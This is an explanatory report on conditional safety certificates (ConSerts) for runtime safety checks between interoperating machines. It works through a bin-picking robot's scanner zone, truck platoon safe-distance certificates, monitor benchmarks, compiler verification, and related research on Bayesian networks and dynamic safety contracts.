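With a scan time of 30 milliseconds, two scans, a processing time of 35 milliseconds and no interference delay, the response time is 2 × 30 + 35 = 95 milliseconds. A person covers 152 millimetres in that time. At an installation height of 300 millimetres, C is 1,080 millimetres. If the two tolerances total 100 millimetres, the scanner needs 152 + 100 + 1,080 = 1,332 millimetres.

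A zone of 2,132 millimetres therefore leaves 800 millimetres, or 0.5 seconds, for the scanner to guarantee. If the engineers raised the number of scans from 2 to 16 to avoid false alarms, the response time would rise to 515 milliseconds, and the scanner could guarantee only 0.08 seconds with the same zone.

The robot's engineers set its demands by working out the worst-case stopping time for each speed setting from the arm's position, the arm's load and the electrical response time. If the robot could measure its load, it could have additional variants that let a lightly loaded arm move faster.

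Suppose the robot needs 0.3 seconds in slow mode and 0.5 seconds in fast mode. The scanner guarantees 0.5 seconds, which would be enough for both modes, but the workspace has to subtract the communication time. If communication takes 0.05 seconds, 0.45 seconds remain and only slow mode is possible. A health and safety engineer must also have approved the installation and confirmed that the speed modes are set up properly.

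Fraunhofer IESE includes the communication delay in its calculation, but no separate term for the majority vote. If a monitor in this chain took another 0.2 seconds to react, only 0.25 seconds would remain, which is too short even for slow mode. The engineers could compensate by enlarging the zone by 320 millimetres. They could also run the monitor a hundred times a second, which would reduce its delay to at most 0.02 seconds if the processor and sensors were fast enough.

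### How much computing power the monitor needs

Fraunhofer IESE tested the monitor on modest hardware, a Nordic nRF52840 board with a 64 MHz ARM Cortex-M4 processor, 1 MB of flash memory and 256 kB of working memory. The board's speed and memory are comparable to those of chips in safety-critical products, although such products do not use the board itself.

The researchers set the filter to three samples, made every piece of evidence false and connected them all with an OR gate. A program can stop evaluating an OR gate at the first true input, so making them all false forced it to examine every one. They timed the recording and filtering of a sample separately from the evaluation of the guarantee. They plotted both times and the size of the compiled program against the number of pieces of evidence, and fitted straight lines to the times.

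One clock cycle on the processor takes about 16 nanoseconds, so a monitor that runs a hundred times a second has 640,000 cycles per run. Even if each piece of evidence took 1,000 cycles, a lot for such simple logic, a certificate with 100 of them would need only about 1.6 milliseconds. Evaluating the logic is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck. Obtaining the evidence may take much longer, especially when several machines have to exchange messages, and the benchmark does not measure this.

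The generated code is also short enough for a person to review by hand. Fraunhofer IESE counted about 150 fixed lines plus roughly 10 for each element of the certificate. The simplified baler certificate has three guarantees, three demands, one runtime evidence and two gates, so its code would be about 240 lines long. The handbook also suggests a test kit to show that the code matches the certificate.

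Such a review finds errors in the translation, but not in the certificate itself. In the handbook's sample code for the robot, the guarantee that the far area is unoccupied is true if the installation has approval and either the zone is empty or a detected object approaches at no more than 2 metres per second. The scanner formula uses an approach speed of only 1.6 metres per second. A person moving at 2 metres per second would cover the extra 800 millimetres in 0.4 seconds, not 0.5. If an actual certificate combined these two speeds, the generated code could reproduce it perfectly and still be unsafe.

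### The compiler and the exchange format

After the review, a compiler turns the Rust code into the program that the device runs. In its 2022 handbook, Fraunhofer IESE acknowledged that it could not yet validate this step. It hoped to use Ferrocene, a long-term project to create a verified Rust compiler, and also wanted the outside libraries that the monitor relies on to be verified.

Another approach is to check each compiled monitor instead of the compiler. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for Copilot, a framework that generates monitors in C. For each monitor, the tool produces a proof that the compiled program and the specification give the same outputs for the same inputs, and that the two either crash in the same circumstances or cannot crash.

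Something similar should be possible for ConSerts because their logic is simple, but it would require a tool that works with their Rust code. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier are working towards verifying a different Rust monitor, R2U2, which checks conditions that extend over time.

The exchange format was also incomplete in 2022. Fraunhofer IESE had not fully integrated ConSerts into Digital Dependability Identities and was continuing this work in the SESAME project. A manufacturer can deal with an unverified compiler by testing its product more thoroughly, but it cannot decide on an exchange format alone, because its partners' tools must read the same files.

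## Truck platoons and assisted living

In 2020, Reich and colleagues, including engineers from the automotive company AVL, worked out certificates for truck platoons. Unlike a tractor and a baler, which check their certificates at a standstill, trucks in a platoon have to keep checking theirs at motorway speed, where a wrong result could lead to a rear-end collision within seconds.

The example platoon has two trucks. A person drives the leader, and the platooning system controls the speed of the follower and its distance from the leader. Driving close behind another truck reduces air resistance and saves fuel, but people react too slowly to do it safely. The follower therefore receives the leader's speed over a wireless link and adjusts the gap automatically. The example does not cover steering or longer platoons.

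### How much distance is safe

The engineers first needed a definition of a safe gap. They took one from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving that Intel and Mobileye published in 2017:

`d_safe = v_F·ρ + ½·a_F·ρ² + (v_F + a_F·ρ)² / (2·b_F) − v_L² / (2·b_L)`

- v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader.
- ρ is the follower's reaction time.
- a_F is the follower's greatest possible acceleration during that time.
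- b_F is the weakest braking to expect from the follower.
- b_L is the strongest braking to expect from the leader.

The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance. The follower continues at its current speed during the reaction time, may accelerate, and then brakes weakly. The last term is the leader's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula omits the reaction time of the leader's driver because the platoon's motion does not change until that driver brakes.

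Suppose both trucks travel at 80 km/h, the reaction time is 0.4 seconds, and the follower could accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s² or more. The leader could brake at up to 9.81 m/s². All these values except the 9.81 m/s² are invented for illustration. The follower needs 8.9 metres for its reaction, 0.1 for acceleration and 42.6 for braking, while the leader needs 25.2 metres to stop. The safe gap is 26.4 metres, most of which comes from the difference in braking distance.

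### Five failures to avoid

The hazard is a gap between trucks that is smaller than the safe distance. Reich and colleagues rate it ASIL D, the strictest grade for road vehicles, so the safety goal is that the trucks never get closer than this distance during platooning.

To find the causes, the engineers use a form of fault tree that follows services instead of data flows. They start with the platooning application and work down through the services it uses, such as the calculation of the braking distance and the measurement of speed. Each failure then belongs to a particular service, which makes it easier to divide the safety concept between two manufacturers later. The analysis leads to five requirements, all at ASIL D:

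| Failure to avoid | Quantities that matter | Treatment in the safety concept |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's reaction distance too short | Follower's speed, reaction time | Monitor the speed, assume the worst reaction time |
| Follower's acceleration distance too short | Acceleration, reaction time | Assume the worst for both |
| Follower's braking distance too short | Follower's speed, acceleration, reaction time, braking | Monitor the speed, assume the worst for the rest |
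| Leader's braking distance too long | Leader's speed and braking | Monitor the speed, assume the strongest braking |
| Actual gap smaller than the intended one | Error in keeping the distance | Assume the largest error |

The first four failures are errors in calculating the gap. In the fifth, the follower calculates the right gap but fails to keep it. The engineers must also show that they have found all the relevant failures, and they use the fault tree and the model of the services as evidence.

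### Assuming the worst or measuring

For each quantity, the engineers can either assume the worst value or monitor the actual one. An assumption needs an argument that the actual value will never be worse. Reich and colleagues suggest assuming that the leader brakes at no more than 9.81 m/s², or 1 g, and justifying this with physics. On a level road, harder braking would require a friction coefficient above 1.

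Worst-case assumptions are simple, but the trucks have to keep the gap they require all the time. If the engineers in the example above also wanted to cover slippery roads, they might have to assume that the follower could brake at only 3 m/s². The safe gap would then be 69 metres, even on dry asphalt. The calculation would also combine a follower on a slippery road with a leader on a dry one. If the trucks could establish that both had a maximum deceleration of exactly 3 m/s², 12 metres would be enough.

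Monitoring avoids some of this waste, but the monitor itself has to meet ASIL D. A guaranteed limit on the speed error is enough, even if the exact speed is unknown, because the follower can widen the gap to allow for the error.

Reich and colleagues chose to monitor both speeds. They then split the reaction time into the follower's computing time and the communication delay. They kept a worst-case assumption for the computing time, while the follower monitors the communication delay, which can vary with the weather. The braking values remained assumptions, and they have by far the largest effect on the gap in the illustrative calculation. Knowing more about the load, the brakes and the road would therefore probably shorten the gap more than measuring speed more accurately.

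### Why the follower takes responsibility

As with the tractor and baler, one system has to be responsible for the safety of the whole, and Reich and colleagues assign this role to the follower. If the wireless link fails, only the follower can bring the platoon into a safe state, for instance by slowing down. The leader's driver might not notice the failure and could not control the follower anyway.

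The leader provides its speed, which it can determine much better with its own sensors than the follower can from behind. This is the only service the follower's certificate demands from the leader. Reich and colleagues recommend keeping such demands to a minimum, because manufacturers have to agree on a definition for each one.

### The two certificates

The follower's ConSert contains three levels:

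- **High quality**, with a small gap, if the error in the leader's speed is at most 2 km/h, the communication delay is under 300 milliseconds and the follower's own speed measurement is healthy.
- **Medium quality**, with a larger gap, if the error in the leader's speed is at most 4 km/h and the other two conditions hold.
- **No safe platooning** otherwise.

The leader's ConSert has matching levels for its speed service:

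- **An error of at most 2 km/h**, if the measurement from the wheel-speed sensors and a separate calculation from the engine speed are both healthy.
- **An error of at most 4 km/h**, if the calculation from the engine speed is healthy.
- **No safe speed information** otherwise.

The leader reaches its best level by using two different measuring principles, so that a single cause is unlikely to distort both results in the same way. If the stability control system, which supplies the wheel speeds, fails, the leader can no longer guarantee 2 km/h, but it can still guarantee 4 km/h. The follower's high-quality guarantee then no longer holds, but its medium-quality one does, so the trucks can continue with a larger gap instead of ending the platoon, as they would have to if there were only one level.

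There is no such intermediate level if the engine-speed calculation fails but the wheel sensors still work, so the leader has no valid guarantee and platooning ends. The engineers could add one if the wheel sensors alone were accurate enough. The communication delay has no intermediate level either. At 80 km/h, a truck travels 6.7 metres in 300 milliseconds. Adding a level for delays of up to 500 milliseconds would lengthen the gap in the illustrative calculation by about 5 metres, which might still be better than ending the platoon whenever the connection gets slightly worse.

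### What the failed sensor costs

The formula also shows how much distance the trucks lose when the wheel-speed measurement fails. Suppose the leader reports 80 km/h and could brake at 9.81 m/s². The dangerous error is a reported speed that is too high, because the follower then overestimates the leader's stopping distance.

| Leader's true speed | Leader's stopping distance | Extra gap needed |
|---|---|---|
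| 80 km/h | 25.2 m | none |
| 78 km/h | 23.9 m | 1.2 m |
| 76 km/h | 22.7 m | 2.5 m |

With the other values from the earlier illustration, the failure would therefore widen the gap by about 1.2 metres, from 27.7 to 28.9 metres, or about 4%. This small increase would allow the platoon to stay together.

When the failure occurs, the trucks are still driving at the smaller gap, which is no longer safe by the new calculation. If the follower slowed down at 1 m/s² while the leader kept its speed, it would take about a second and a half to widen the gap by 1.2 metres, plus the time the monitors take to notice the fault. Reich and colleagues do not discuss this interval. The engineers could keep the larger gap from the start, but then the high-quality level would bring no benefit. Otherwise, they would have to show that the last good speed reading remains accurate enough until the follower has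 fallen back.

The 2020 paper does not report a road trial, which would be a good way to examine such transitions. It derives the safety concept and the certificates as models, and concludes from this that the method can connect established safety engineering with checks during operation.

### Certificates for software on shared hardware

The platoon certificates cover what one truck needs from the other. A truck's own programs can also interfere with each other if they run on the same processor. The European research project EMC2 dealt with this problem. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, it concerned integrating applications with different levels of safety and security on one computing platform.

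*Multidirectional modular conditional safety certificates* (2015) presents an extension of ConSerts from this project, led by Tiago Amorim. The extension adds "vertical" demands, which an application makes on the hardware and basic software beneath it, to the "horizontal" ones between applications. The systems check the vertical demands first, because an application cannot meet its guarantees to other applications unless its own platform supports it.

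The example is a hybrid powertrain from AVL. One program controls an electric motor, and another switches the motor off if there is a risk of overload. Both use the same analogue-to-digital converter, so an update to the second program is safe only if neither program can interfere with the other through the converter. The two programs also depend on each other's services, and Fraunhofer IESE's later composition tool cannot represent such mutual demands directly. The 2015 work was a concept, and a demonstrator had not yet been built.

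Amorim, Ratasich and colleagues (2018) gave another automotive example in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*. They combined the certificates with a method that replaces a failed service by calculating the missing information from other data in the vehicle. They used the certificates to check both the replacement and software upgrades.

### Whether true-or-false conditions are enough

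In *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (2019), Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues criticise ConSerts for allowing only true-or-false conditions and propose Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. It can combine several uncertain measurements into a probability for the state of the whole system.

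Their example is also a two-vehicle platoon. The follower can be in six states, each with a prescribed action. If it is too fast or too close, for example, it slows down. If it cannot verify the distance or the speed limit, it switches to using only its own sensors.

Kabir and colleagues generated test cases at random and present six of them, one for each state. With exact inputs, the network identified the right state every time. However, all six cases used a fixed safe distance of 5 metres, at speeds ranging from 37 to 77 miles per hour. The tests therefore show that the network selects the intended action, but not that the distances would be safe on a road.

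In a further example with uncertain inputs, the network produced these probabilities:

| State | Probability |
|---|---|
| Distance and speed both acceptable | 53% |
| Too fast, but at a safe distance | 13% |
| Too close, but within the speed limit | 6% |
| Too fast and too close | 1% |
| So close that the vehicle must stop | 0% |
| Distance or speed limit not verifiable | 26% |

Kabir and colleagues choose the most probable state, so the vehicle would continue as before. But there is a 7% probability that it is too close, and in another 26% of cases it cannot determine whether everything is in order. An assessor could hardly accept this for an ASIL D goal. A better rule would be to continue only if the probability of an unsafe distance were below a very low limit.

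Such a limit would turn the probability back into a true-or-false condition, which a ConSert could use as runtime evidence, so the two methods seem to complement each other. Kabir and colleagues left the connection with ConSerts to future work. Both platoon papers belong to the European project DEIS, in which researchers explored Bayesian networks for monitoring the vehicle and its surroundings and used ConSerts to match guarantees with demands.

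### Whether engineers can plan all the variants

Müller (2019) raises a different objection in his doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems*. A ConSert can switch only between complete modes that engineers defined in advance, which makes it hard to adjust a single parameter during operation. Müller considers this an advantage for safety when machines simply connect and then work together, because it leaves as little as possible to decide at runtime, but too restrictive for vehicles that must constantly respond to each other and to traffic.

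His alternative, dynamic safety contracts, can pass on numbers as well as true-or-false results. If the leader's speed error were at most 3 km/h, for example, a platoon with ConSerts would have to use the 4 km/h level and add 2.5 metres to the gap. With dynamic safety contracts, the follower could use the 3 km/h figure to calculate that adding 1.9 metres was enough.

A difference of 0.6 metres hardly justifies a new method, but the advantage grows when several quantities vary at once. Five levels each for speed error, communication delay and road friction would give 125 combinations, and an assessor would have to confirm that each was safe. A formula could cover them all, but the assessor would have to examine it over its whole range. The evaluation also becomes more complicated, because a device can no longer reduce everything to a compact diagram of yes-or-no conditions.

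Müller tested the contracts in a detailed simulation of two off-road utility vehicles. A person steered the first with a virtual control panel, while the second followed automatically. He triggered the dangerous situations identified in his safety analysis and found that the second vehicle reacted as specified. The real vehicles already had the necessary sensors but were not ready for use for legal reasons. Müller acknowledges that a simulation cannot fully reproduce effects such as tyre grip, and names tests on real control units as a next step.

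In a second example, a networked car parked itself in a garage. Müller could reuse the module that checks the vehicle's speed, but he needed a garage-specific one to calculate how far the car was still allowed to drive. His contracts still depend on engineers to foresee which quantities matter and how the vehicle should react. In their Bayesian approach, Kabir and colleagues likewise assume that engineers can identify every possible state during development.

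### Assisted living

Ambient assisted living uses sensors and other connected devices to help older or disabled people live independently at home. It was one of the original motivations for ConSerts. In 2009, *Runtime safety models in open systems of systems* named it and communication between cars as future fields that would need open, flexible and safe systems.

Accounts of the later work cover homes much less than farms or trucks. Schneider, Becker and Trapp describe *Approaching runtime trust assurance in open adaptive systems* (2011) as a position paper. It gives an overview of Plug&Safe, their approach to checking safety when systems connect, and discusses extending it to other aspects of trust, such as security and reliability. Its abstract mentions no assisted-living scenario, prototype or trial. The 2013 feasibility study was agricultural, and there is no indication that Schneider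 based the favourable verdict in his 2014 thesis on a test in a home.

For now, assisted living is therefore best seen as a possible application. Shutting down would also be a more serious problem there than on a farm. A baler that loses its guarantees can stop, and the farmer loses only time. If a fall detection system switched itself off because a sensor had failed, the resident might lie on the floor without help. Its default level would have to include some action, such as alerting a carer that fall detection had stopped.

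### Acceptance by industry and certifiers

In 2018 Schneider and Trapp stated that their approach had proved applicable and been accepted in several industrial applications involving independent certification bodies. They named neither the applications nor the bodies, so readers cannot tell whether the certifiers approved a finished product, assessed a prototype or only found the concept reasonable.

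A year later, Müller was more cautious about his own, more flexible method, writing that it was difficult to estimate whether certification authorities would accept it. He also noted that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, does not allow safety-related functions to be configurable during operation. The developers of a platoon that switches between two guarantees on the motorway would at least have to explain how it complies with this rule.

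Trapp offers a possible start to such an explanation by comparing each step that systems take in operation with its equivalent in development, and requiring comparable safety assurance for both. ConSerts involve only prepared variants, and switching to one resembles choosing a configuration. Inventing a new behaviour resembles modifying the product, which would require engineers to analyse the effects and verify at least the changed parts again.

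There appear to be no published trials or deployments of ConSerts in trucks or homes from 2025 or 2026. The bin-picking robot in Fraunhofer IESE's handbook is a more concrete example than the platoon or the assisted-living work, because its risk assessment refers to a real demonstrator. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology supplied this use case for the FabOS project.
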